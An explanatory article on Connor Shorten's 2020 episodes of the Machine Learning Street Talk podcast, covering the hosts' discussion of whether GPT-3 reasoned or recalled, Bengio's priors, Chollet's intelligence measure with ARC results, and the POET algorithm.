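# Connor Shorten on Machine Learning Street Talk in 2020

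## Shorten's part in the show, April to June 2020

Machine Learning Street Talk is a podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence research. Connor Shorten, Tim Scarfe and Yannic Kilcher started it in April 2020. All three already had YouTube channels about machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Shorten ran Henry AI Labs, Scarfe ran Machine Learning Dojo, and Kilcher published under his own name. Shorten's name appears in the show's episode descriptions from 24 April to 24 June 2020.

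In those two months the hosts discussed GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by predicting one piece after another.

### A founder of the show

Shorten helped start Machine Learning Street Talk. The notes to the first episode, *Exploring Open-Ended Algorithms* (2020), introduce Scarfe, Shorten and Kilcher as "Three YouTubers" and name their channels. The next sentence is "We made a new YouTube channel called Machine Learning Street Talk." The notes list the week's special guests separately: Mathew Salvaris, Eric Craeymeersch, Keith Duggar and Dmitri Soshnikov. The episode was about POET, a program that invents its own training tasks, and the notes link to videos that Shorten and Kilcher had each made about it.

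In the notes to the second episode, an interview, the writer (who can only be Scarfe) reported that "Yannic, Connor and I" had spoken with the guest. The notes contain nothing about who chose the topics, invited the guests or edited the recordings, so it remains unclear how the three divided the work behind the show.

### Papers, keynotes and authors

The hosts had not settled on a format. In the notes to an early episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, they asked listeners whether the talk was too technical and whether they preferred group discussions, interviews with experts or "chats between the three of us". The episodes that list Shorten include discussions of papers, reactions to a keynote lecture, and interviews with researchers about their work.

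In the episode with that appeal to listeners, the hosts discussed a paper on T5, the Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, a Google model that treats every language task as text in and text out. A user gets a translation by putting a short instruction before the sentence, and the model classifies a film review by writing the label as a word. Using one set-up for all tasks let Google's researchers compare design choices in transfer learning, where a model trains first on a large amount of general text and then on a particular task. The hosts went through the choice of architecture, the size and make-up of the training data, the second round of training and the best use of extra computing power. They then talked about embodied cognition (the idea that thinking depends on having a body and acting in the world), meta-learning (learning how to learn) and how to measure intelligence. The episode lasted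 an hour and forty minutes.

The keynotes came from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that opened all its sessions to the public online in 2020. The well-known researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the keynote, and the hosts recorded a reaction of more than two hours to each half. LeCun spoke mostly about self-supervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts from visible ones, and about energy-based models (EBMs). An EBM takes an input x and a possible answer y and computes an energy E(x, y), a number that is low when the two fit together. It predicts by searching for the y with the lowest energy. If x is the start of a video and y a continuation, several different continuations can all have low energy, whereas a network with a single output might blend them into a blur. The hosts were learning some of this material as they made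 the show, and wrote, "Don't worry if you hadn't heard of EBMs before, neither had we!"

Bengio's half was titled "Deep Learning Priors Associated with Conscious Processing". A prior is an assumption or piece of knowledge built into a learner before it sees any data. For example, the designer of an image program may build in the assumption that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another corner of the picture. Priors affect generalization, which is performance on cases that differ from those seen in training. A good prior lets a program learn more from fewer examples, but a wrong one causes mistakes.

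One interview was with Harri Valpola, founder and chief executive of Curious AI. It continued a conversation from the Bengio episode about System 1 and System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's labels for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People use System 1 to recognise a face and System 2 to do long multiplication in their heads. Valpola's field, model-based reinforcement learning, has a rough counterpart to System 2. A program learns a model of its surroundings, tries out sequences of actions inside that model, and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

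The learned model is the weak point, since a planner that searches hard enough will find actions that look excellent only because the model's predictions are wrong. Acting on such a plan could be expensive in a paper mill or a sewage works, two of the settings Valpola described. Valpola and colleagues had proposed using a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore corrupted data to its usual form. Because it restores familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly, its error can serve as a penalty that keeps the planner to situations like those in the model's training data.

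According to the timed notes to this interview, each host had an introductory segment before the main conversation. Scarfe spoke on the difficulties of the method, Shorten for about two minutes on other recent papers, and Kilcher for about twelve minutes on the paper by Valpola's group. The Bengio episode has a "Connor Intro" of under two minutes. In the show's notes to the GPT-3 episode, "(Connor)" appears beside a segment of similar length on ZeRO, Microsoft's method of splitting the training of a large model over many processors. These lengths don't show how much Shorten talked overall, because the timed lists give topics for the main conversations but rarely name speakers.

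In the first of the two remaining interviews, Aravind Srinivas discussed CURL, a method for programs that learn to act from camera images or game screens. CURL trains a network to give similar codes to two random crops of the same image and different codes to crops of different images. The acting program then learns from the codes instead of the raw pixels. The other interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Facebook Research* (2020), was with Marie-Anne Lachaux, Baptiste Roziere and Guillaume Lample, who had built a system that translates code from one programming language into another. The system learned from separate collections of code in each language, without matched pairs of programs. Kilcher covered the same paper alone in *TransCoder* and reproduced its abstract, in which the Facebook team reported that their system clearly outperformed commercial translators based on hand-written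 rules. Kilcher was by then publishing a video on a new paper every day, at least from 15 to 19 June.

### The eight episodes

The dates below come from the podcast feed of Machine Learning Street Talk (2020) and its continuation. The videos may be older. Three episodes, including those on T5 and LeCun, are dated 19 May in the feed, which suggests that the show released a backlog that day.

| Date in feed (2020) | Subject | Format | Guests |
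|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | POET | Paper discussion | Salvaris, Craeymeersch, Duggar, Soshnikov |
| 2 May | CURL | Author interview | Srinivas |
| 19 May | T5 | Paper discussion | None |
| 19 May | LeCun's ICLR keynote | Reaction | None |
| 22 May | Bengio's ICLR keynote | Reaction | None |
| 25 May | System 2 and planning | Author interview | Valpola |
| 6 June | GPT-3 | Paper discussion | None |
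| 24 June | Translation of programming languages | Author interview | Lachaux, Roziere, Lample |

Shorten may have taken part in more. The feed of Machine Learning Street Talk (2020) has six other episodes from May to July whose notes speak of "we" and list no hosts:

- Jonathan Frankle on pruning neural networks, that is, removing connections they can do without (19 May)
- Jordan Edwards of Microsoft on running machine learning in business (3 June)
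- François Chollet's paper on how to measure intelligence (19 June)
- Zak Jost, a research scientist at Amazon with a YouTube channel (30 June)
- Robert Lange, a doctoral student in Berlin (8 July)
- Sayak Paul, on data augmentation and the AI scene in India, among other things (17 July)

It is a fair guess that "we" included Shorten in the first three cases, since the episodes around them list the usual trio. But Scarfe also used the feed for material from Machine Learning Dojo, such as a conversation with Craeymeersch on 2 June, so an episode could appear there without the other two founders. The doubt matters most for the Chollet episode because of its subject. Shorten's voice on the recording would confirm that Shorten took part, but the notes alone don't justify attributing any opinion in the episode to Shorten.

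### When Shorten stepped back

The Facebook interview of 24 June is the last episode with Shorten's name in its notes. The three summer interviews with Jost, Lange and Paul followed, and then the feed has no episodes between 17 July and 7 September. When the show resumed, its notes began to list the panel each time, starting with Scarfe, Kilcher and Duggar on 7 September. Eighteen episodes from that date to 13 December have named panels, and Shorten is on none of them.

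Shorten's regular appearances ended between 24 June and 7 September 2020, and the seven-week break covers most of that period. Former guests took his place. Duggar, a guest in the first episode, became a regular. Paul was interviewing others by 14 September, and Jost joined a panel on 3 October.

Three descriptions of the show as a whole reflect the new arrangement, and none mentions Shorten. In an undated one from Machine Learning Street Talk, Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar manage the show. In another, also from the show, Scarfe and Duggar run it and Kilcher appears regularly. That description is placed above episode 77, so it dates from 2022 or later. In the third, Scarfe is in charge and Duggar is the regular.

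The descriptions and notes contain no reason for the change and no statement about it by Shorten or Scarfe. Notes to dozens of later episodes, the latest from April 2025, do not list Shorten as a returning guest. The notes to a January 2021 episode with Kenneth Stanley, one of the researchers behind POET, describe the first show as being about that work but do not list who hosted it.

Shorten went on to host the Weaviate Podcast, which shares its name with a company that makes databases for AI. Shorten lists vector search and retrieval-augmented language modelling as interests on a profile at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Vector search finds items by comparing numerical codes for their content. In retrieval-augmented language modelling, a language model draws on documents fetched by a search.

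### The other Connor

From November 2020, "Connor" in the episode notes usually means Connor Leahy or Connor Tann rather than Shorten. Leahy, an engineer at the company Aleph Alpha and a founder of the research group EleutherAI, first appeared on 1 November and again on 8 and 28 November. By 13 December he was on the panel that questioned the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The timed notes then use only his first name, as they had for Shorten in the spring. Tann, a data scientist, was a guest in January 2021 and joined a panel that March.

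Leahy first appeared more than four months after Shorten's last credit, in the earliest episode in the feed about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them. Shorten and Leahy are easiest to confuse on GPT-3, which Shorten discussed in June and Leahy discussed in all three of the November episodes.

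## Whether GPT-3 reasoned or recalled its training text

Shorten, Scarfe and Kilcher released their GPT-3 episode on 6 June 2020. Their main conversation opened with the question "Is GPT-3 reasoning?" According to the timed list in Machine Learning Street Talk's *OpenAI GPT-3* (2020), they returned to it when discussing mathematics, generalization and "Memorization machines". These segments take up about half an hour of the nearly two-hour recording.

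As with the other episodes, the list doesn't include the names of the speakers in the main conversation. The arguments below therefore come from written sources, and none can be attributed to a particular host.

### How GPT-3 picks up a task from its input

GPT-3 reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.7 of a word each. Its input holds up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its parameters through further training on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI left the parameters unchanged and instead put a few examples in the input, a method called in-context learning.

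"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on words with their letters moved round in a cycle. The input is a series of lines such as "lyinevitab = inevitably", followed by a line with a new scrambled word that stops after the equals sign. GPT-3 predicts the text that comes next. After all those examples, the most likely continuation is an unscrambled word, so the prediction serves as an answer. With an instruction and no examples, GPT-3 got under 4% of the words right. With one example it got about 22% right, and with a hundred it got about 38%.

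Brown and colleagues took the rise as a sign that GPT-3 learned the task on the spot, since few web pages contain words scrambled in this way. In a footnote, however, they left open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. On a related task, restoring words spelled backwards, GPT-3 scored under 1% even with a hundred examples.

The hosts write in their notes that anyone using GPT-3 to judge whether a Yelp review is positive has to fit the sample reviews and the new review into the same 2,048 tokens.

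### Shorten's segment on ZeRO

Shorten's introductory segment was about how to fit such a large model into memory during training. Besides each parameter, the processors have to store its gradient (which way to adjust it, and how strongly) and some running averages that the training method uses. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The processors OpenAI used held at most 32 gigabytes each.

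In ordinary data parallelism, every processor keeps a full copy of all this and works on its own share of the text. ZeRO removes much of the duplication by having each processor store and update only its own slice, then pass the results to the others. Its first stage divides up the running averages, and ZeRO-2 also divides up the gradients.

According to the episode notes, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with the help of ZeRO-2. The GPT-3 paper's section on training does not support this. Brown and colleagues wrote that they split the model across processors, both within single matrix multiplications and between layers, on a cluster that Microsoft provided. They mentioned neither ZeRO nor DeepSpeed, the Microsoft software that includes it. ZeRO-2 alone would not have been enough, because it leaves a full copy of the parameters on every processor, and GPT-3's take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.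 OpenAI could have combined the two methods, but the hosts may have just assumed it used ZeRO-2 because Microsoft provided the cluster and was publicising ZeRO-2 that spring.

### The case for learned procedures

Several results suggest that GPT-3 did more than store text. A model that only stored text should do badly on problems that its training text doesn't contain. Brown and colleagues told GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and it wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed at each other". The sentence is clumsy, but GPT-3 can hardly have copied it. GPT-3 also scored 65% on 374 analogy questions of the kind once used in the SAT, an American college entrance exam, against an average of 57% for college applicants. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who tried the model at length, described its "eerie runtime learning capabilities" in *GPT 3* and taught it tasks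 by writing instructions and examples.

Connor Leahy, the later guest, said he used to think bigger models just memorized more, according to an online paraphrase of a podcast segment, *Common Deep Learning Critique "It's just memorization"*. The GPT-3 paper changed his mind because the model learned a great deal about the contents of its training data even though it was trained on most of it only once.

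The paper's figures partly support him. Filtered web pages supplied 60% of the training text, and GPT-3 was trained on less than half of that collection. But it was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over, and a well-known fact may appear on thousands of web pages, so the model can encounter it thousands of times in one pass through the data. GPT-3 could also recite text: Willison's *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* points to a Berkeley report from December 2020 in which the model produced a full page of the first Harry Potter book.

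### The case for recall

GPT-3's training text included 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages, and most questions resemble something in a collection that large. A model that stored much of it and blended the passages most like its input could write new sentences and answer many questions without using a general procedure. It would fail on questions about things that everyone knows but hardly anyone writes down. Brown and colleagues noticed this weakness in GPT-3 with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" GPT-3 also did little better than chance on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another.

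In *MIT Technology Review* that August, Marcus and Davis (2020) reported that GPT-3 had serious problems in every area of reasoning they tested. They had no access to the model themselves, so a colleague ran a fairly small number of prompts for them. These tests were enough to show that failures were easy to find, but not to estimate how common they were.

The hosts seem to have discussed how to check for recall, because one segment is labelled "Nearest neighbour probes / watermarks". A nearest-neighbour search would take a passage that GPT-3 wrote and look for the most similar passages in the training data. Outsiders couldn't do this because OpenAI had not released the data. Kilcher had offered his own explanation in a solo video on 29 May, *GPT-3* (2020). He spent nearly six minutes on a segment called "What I think is happening", but the published outline gives only that segment's title.

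A year later, Shorten, Khoshgoftaar and Furht (2021) wrote about these questions in *Text Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, a survey of ways to make extra training examples by altering existing ones. They called recent progress in generative models, including GPT-3, "astounding", and wrote that deep learning is good at interpolating between the examples it has seen but struggles to extrapolate beyond them. One possible remedy was "brute force training", in which the training text covers so much of the language that no test can fall outside it. They left open whether that was a reasonable plan.

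This is close to the view that GPT-3 recalled its training text, because a model would look general if its training set were big enough to leave little out. But the passage is about deep learning as a whole, and the paper does not apply it to GPT-3.

The same survey describes a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate both islanders well enough to stand in for either. When one of them meets a bear and asks for advice, the octopus can't help, because it has learned the patterns in the messages but nothing about the world they describe. Bender and Koller concluded that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone. Shorten and colleagues found the distinction between form and meaning very interesting, but they also cited work suggesting that parts of the language-modelling task could lead to meaning.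 They did not reach a verdict, and Shorten's other writing from the period comes no closer to one.

### What the arithmetic showed

Arithmetic is a good test because it is easy to write problems that almost nobody has written down before. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, and the web may well contain most of them. There are a million for numbers below 1,000 and ten billion for numbers below 100,000. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each kind, with worked examples in the input, and accepted only exact answers.

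| Type of problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on three one-digit numbers | 21.3% |

OpenAI then searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written either with symbols or with words such as "plus". It found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had solved about 1,600 of the additions. If GPT-3 had looked up those answers, the search must have missed about 99% of the problems it had stored, perhaps because they were in tables or worded differently. That is hard to believe, so plain lookup is a poor explanation of the three-digit scores. GPT-3's wrong answers also suggest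 that it was calculating, because it often failed to carry a 1.

The drop to 10% accuracy on five-digit sums counts against the view that GPT-3 reasoned. The rule for carrying is the same in every column, so a person who has mastered it on paper can add five-digit numbers too. But GPT-3 answered straight away, without working on paper, and people also lose track when they do long sums in their heads. Blending many similar sums would also tend to produce an answer with one wrong digit, so the errors don't settle whether GPT-3 reasoned or recalled.

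The researchers also worried that the training data might contain questions from other tests. They had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they set aside every question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data and scored GPT-3 on the rest. Most scores barely changed. The Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, was an exception. The check flagged 45% of its questions, and the score was 2.6% lower on the others. So copied test questions can't account for most of GPT-3's results, although a check for long shared runs of words would miss looser kinds of recall.

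### Common numbers and rare ones

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues looked for one of those looser kinds of recall. A model that has learned to multiply should do as well with 23 as with 24, regardless of which number is more common in its training text. They needed public training data to count how often each number appeared, so they used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller models, all from Leahy's group, EleutherAI.

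"Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning" tested GPT-J on multiplying numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. It compared the model's accuracy on problems whose first number was among the most common tenth in the training data with its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the rarest tenth. With two worked examples in the input, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right overall, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the common numbers than for the rare ones. For addition, it got 88% right, and the gap was 17 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training data.

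In a harder version, the researchers replaced "times" with "#", so GPT-J had to work out the operation from the examples. Its accuracy was 3% with two examples and 11% with sixteen. The gap disappeared on only one task, converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. GPT-J got all of those right with sixteen examples.

Razeghi and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's search for whole problems can't detect an effect that comes from single numbers. Their result doesn't show that the models had memorized the answers. Round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with training, and the researchers made no causal claim. A model could also have a real procedure that works more reliably on familiar numbers. GPT-3 is about thirty times the size of GPT-J, so its gap may have been quite different.

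Still, the finding makes it unlikely that these models had learned multiplication as a general rule. GPT-3 most likely fell somewhere between reasoning and recall, having learned pieces of procedures that worked on short and familiar cases but failed on others.

### News, bias and politics

The hosts spent most of the last half-hour on how language models might affect society, the part of the episode most related to AI risk. They began with generated news. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 real articles and had it write the text. About 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article they saw. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On articles from a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time. Accuracy was also 52% for longer articles of about 500 words.

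GPT-3's most convincing fake news article was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and readers correctly identified it as machine-written only 12% of the time. The article cites *The Washington Post* for its claims, although GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headline. A false report can fool readers whether or not the model reasons, and the researchers linked the experiment to possible misuse.

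The episode's longest segment, at almost 24 minutes, is labeled "Sampling data for language models / bias / fairness / politics". The GPT-3 paper shows how sampling leads to the other topics. OpenAI's researchers filtered web pages by their similarity to text collections they considered high quality. They also sampled those collections more heavily relative to their size, so Wikipedia was under 1% of the available text but 3% of the training mix. The people who choose the reference collections therefore influence whose writing the model imitates. The notes don't record what Shorten or the others thought about this.

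### The panel changes its mind

By September, Scarfe and Duggar were discussing whether neural networks reason, along with articles by Gary Marcus and Walid Saba against deep learning, according to the notes to *Explainability, Reasoning, Priors and GPT-3* (2020). On 8 November, Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher and Leahy recorded a 13-minute segment called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". The segment appears in the timed list of Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (2020), which includes neither their old view nor their new one. Shorten was no longer on the panel, so "we" includes at most two of the three hosts from June.

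The next segments are about prompt engineering, which is writing inputs that get good results, and whether it might be a new form of software development. That suggests the panel had come to think better of GPT-3, at least as a tool, though they probably still did not credit it with reasoning. Later that month the panel tried GPT-3 in *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, and the part with Leahy includes the topics "Why cant GPT-3 reason?" and "pattern matching is Turing complete". A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. If pattern matching can do that, it differs less sharply from reasoning than it seems to.

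*What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020), a post on the blog New Savanna, recommended a discussion more than three hours long, apparently this one, for Scarfe and Duggar's exchange on that contrast. The blogger came away convinced that nobody had a useful framework for thinking about minds and machines.

### Later models

In 2020 it was news that a language model could add three-digit numbers. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, and newer models are stronger still. Whether the process is called reasoning or recall, language models can now solve far harder problems than GPT-3 could.

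A later model's success shows that the limits of 2020 were not permanent, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-3 was doing. Developers now train models to work through a problem in many steps before they answer, whereas GPT-3 answered sums without intermediate steps. GPT-3 could still have been blending stored text when it got 345 plus 678 right.

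## What intelligence is and how machines might generalize

GPT-3 added three-digit numbers far better than five-digit ones, although the same rule covers both. Three other episodes from the spring of 2020 covered work meant to help machines generalize better. Yoshua Bengio hoped to give neural networks better priors. François Chollet, then at Google, thought the field was measuring the wrong thing. POET generated its own training tasks, which left less for people to design.

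### Bengio's sparse factor graph

Bengio thought deep learning had made good progress on fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and much less on deliberate System 2 thinking. In an interview for Armilla AI's *People & AI*, he said System 2 lets people generalize, imagine and build causal models, abilities "still lacking in state of the art machine learning". He wanted neural networks to learn facts and rules themselves, with some help from priors suited to conscious thought, rather than go back to symbolic AI, in which programmers write them down by hand.

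A conscious thought involves very few things. Someone crossing a road sees thousands of details, but the thought "the light is red, so that car will stop" is about two or three of them. Attention selects them. VentureBeat (2020), reporting on the keynote, described attention as how a person or an algorithm focuses on one or a few elements. Bengio turned this into an assumption about the world, that each piece of knowledge connects only a few of the concepts people use in conscious thought. A sparse factor graph expresses this assumption mathematically.

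Take ten yes-or-no variables, such as whether it rained, whether the road is wet and whether the bus is late. They have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A table with a probability for every combination needs 1,023 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. Now suppose the variables form a chain in which each one interacts directly only with its neighbours. The probability of a combination is then a product of nine factors:

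P(x₁, …, x₁₀) = f₁(x₁, x₂) × f₂(x₂, x₃) × … × f₉(x₉, x₁₀) / Z

Each factor is a table with four entries, one for each combination of two yes-or-no values, so the whole chain has 36 entries. With twenty variables, the chain has 76 entries, while the full table needs more than a million. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A program with fewer numbers to learn needs fewer examples, and it can reuse what it has learned. Suppose the ten facts about a morning form a combination that wasn't in the training data. A factor that connects rain to wet roads still applies, but the full table has a separate entry for that combination and no data to fill it. However, if the first and last variables affect each other directly, the chain is wrong, and more data won't fix it.

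Bengio assumed that each factor involves few variables, but he did not assume a chain. The network would still have to discover the variables, which is probably the hardest part because a camera provides pixels, not variables such as "rain" or "bus". He also expected a change in the world to affect only a few factors. If the bus company changes its timetable, rain still makes roads wet, so a learner with the right variables needs to revise only one or two factors.

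According to the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *ICLR 2020* (2020), the hosts spent about four minutes each on the factor graph and sparse change, nearly 26 minutes on knowledge that people can and can't put into words, and 17 on how Bengio's programme differs from symbolic AI. The notes give no topic for Shorten's brief introduction, so it is unclear whether Shorten agreed with Bengio.

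### New combinations of familiar parts

Anyone who understands "the cup is left of the book" and knows what a lamp is can understand "the lamp is left of the book". This is systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The hosts discussed it for about ten minutes, and their notes link to a 2018 study by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Shikhar Murty and colleagues, *Systematic Generalization: What Is Required and Can It Be Learned?*

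The researchers made simple pictures of five scattered letters or digits and asked yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the A is above the S. With 36 characters, there are 1,260 ordered pairs. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, so they covered 36 pairs, or under 3%. The researchers then tested the networks on the pairs they had left out. They repeated this with more second characters for each first character to see how much variety each kind of network needed.

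General-purpose networks did badly on new pairs when training included only one or two partners per character. Neural module networks, which assemble small networks to suit each question, could do much better. The best arrangement was a tree in which one module looked for the first character, another for the second, and a third combined their outputs to determine the relation. It got almost every new pair right after training with a single partner per character. A chain of modules did little better than guessing in the hardest version.

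The structure had to be right, and in this case people had supplied it. When the researchers let the network learn its own layout, it often settled on one that generalized badly. They concluded that systematic generalization may require explicit priors as well as modules, which is close to Bengio's view.

*CLOSURE*, a 2019 follow-up, weakens the case for modules. Bahdanau and colleagues took networks that correctly answered 97–99% of questions about pictures of simple 3D shapes and tested them on new combinations of familiar phrases. The networks often failed. A module network also did badly, even when the researchers gave it the correct sequence of steps for each question, although a redesigned version did better. Both studies used tiny artificial worlds in which the designers knew every object and relation, and nobody has a complete list of these for ordinary language.

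### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Suppose two programs learn a new card game, one from 50 practice games and the other from five million, and both end up winning 60% of their matches. They are equally skilled, but Chollet would call the first one more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge. If its programmer had written a good strategy into it, we could infer little about its ability to learn from those 50 games.

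Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, from 2019, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. According to the abstract, which makes up most of the notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Francois Chollet* (2020), unlimited priors or training data let experimenters "buy" any level of skill and so hide how well a system generalizes. In simplified form, for tasks on which a system reaches a given level of skill, his measure is

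intelligence ≈ average of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the training examples show. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. In an example with invented numbers, the card game has a difficulty of 0.6 and both programs have priors of 0.1. If the quick learner's experience is 0.1 and the slow learner's is 0.9, their scores are 3 and 0.6. The quick learner is therefore five times as intelligent by this measure, although both programs win 60% of their matches.

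Chollet expressed these quantities in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. No general method can calculate that length, so nobody can work out a real system's exact score. His practical substitute, ARC, is meant to compare people and machines fairly by requiring only knowledge close to what people have from birth, such as that objects hold together, small collections can be counted and some shapes enclose others.

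An ARC puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, then one more grid without its partner. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid with every cell correct. In one puzzle, the left-hand grids contain wobbly green outlines, some closed and some with gaps, and in the right-hand grids the space inside every closed outline is yellow. An interviewee from the project said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the solver learns "a mini skill" from the question and then has to demonstrate it. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers helps little.

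People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that every puzzle can be solved without training, but a typical person might not solve them all.

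The hosts were already interested in Chollet a month before they covered his paper. The opening of the Bengio episode includes two minutes on Chollet's view of intelligence and consciousness, and the episode notes link to the paper. Shorten's part in the Chollet episode is unconfirmed.

### POET's loop

POET, the subject of the first episode, is short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer. Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber built it to work on side-view obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. Each agent is a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. POET starts with an almost flat course and one untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

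1. **Change the environments.** When an agent does well enough on its course, POET makes altered copies of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or taller stumps. It throws out copies that are too easy or too hard for the current agents and favours those least like earlier courses.
2. **Train the agents.** Each agent practises on its own course. POET tries many small random changes to the network's parameters and moves the parameters towards the changes that score well.
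3. **Move agents between environments.** POET tries the agents on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over and trains there.

Moving agents between courses is useful because practice on one course can get an agent stuck in a bad habit. In one run, the agent on the flat course shuffled along with a knee on the ground. Its offspring had to stand up to get over the stumps on another course. The upright walker beat the shuffler when POET moved it back to the flat course. The researchers at Uber concluded that the best sequence of lessons is often "counter-intuitive or even backwards", since harder tasks can lead to better solutions to simpler ones. Agents failed on POET's hardest courses when they trained on them from scratch, and also when they followed a sequence of courses leading straight to them.

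A short list of obstacles limited the original POET. In *Enhanced POET* (2020), Wang and colleagues used another small network to draw the terrain, which allowed many more shapes. To recognise a new kind of challenge without listing its features by hand, they ran all the agents on each new course and ranked them by score. If the ranking differs from the rankings on other courses, the new course rewards different abilities. They measured progress by counting the new courses that POET created and eventually solved.

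The unsigned notes from Machine Learning Street Talk include the enthusiastic claim that "it's better to trust the machine to develop the learning curriculum". They follow Uber's own article closely, even repeating its image of a "radiating tree" of challenges, so the claim is poor evidence of what Shorten in particular thought. The notes also do not summarise Shorten's own video on POET.

### How much to build in

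Bahdanau and colleagues got near-perfect generalization from very little data by giving a network the right layout, but someone had to find that layout first. POET's designers did not teach their agents how to clear a gap, and the agents learned from an enormous amount of practice instead.

People still designed much of POET, including the walker's body, the physics, the scoring and the limits for "too easy" and "too hard". An obstacle course can make skills like balance useful, but never subtraction. So POET moves the problem from designing lessons to designing a world that can produce them. That is worthwhile for a walker, but general intelligence would need a far richer world. *Enhanced POET* cites natural evolution as the inspiration but doesn't show that a computer could match it.

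Chollet's definition requires researchers to count what they build into a system, but it doesn't settle how much they should build in. The tree of modules counts as a prior and POET's practice counts as experience, so researchers have to account for both.

Results on ARC give some idea of what each approach can achieve. Nicky Case and Nora Danger built a program without a neural network that uses hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge and searches for short rules. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they report a score of 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, the program reached 31.53% in the contest. Mithil Vakde instead trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that it scored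 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and thinks ARC has still not been solved without language models, large amounts of artificial data or human-designed shortcuts.

### ARC in 2026

Large models have nearly solved all three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original set, ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. These scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organisation that runs the tests:

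| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI, 17 November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google, 10 November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 9 November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines, 5 November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (17 October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

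GPT-3 scored 0% on the original puzzles in 2020, and larger models raised the best GPT score only to 5% over the next four years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in March, according to The Decoder, and GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September.

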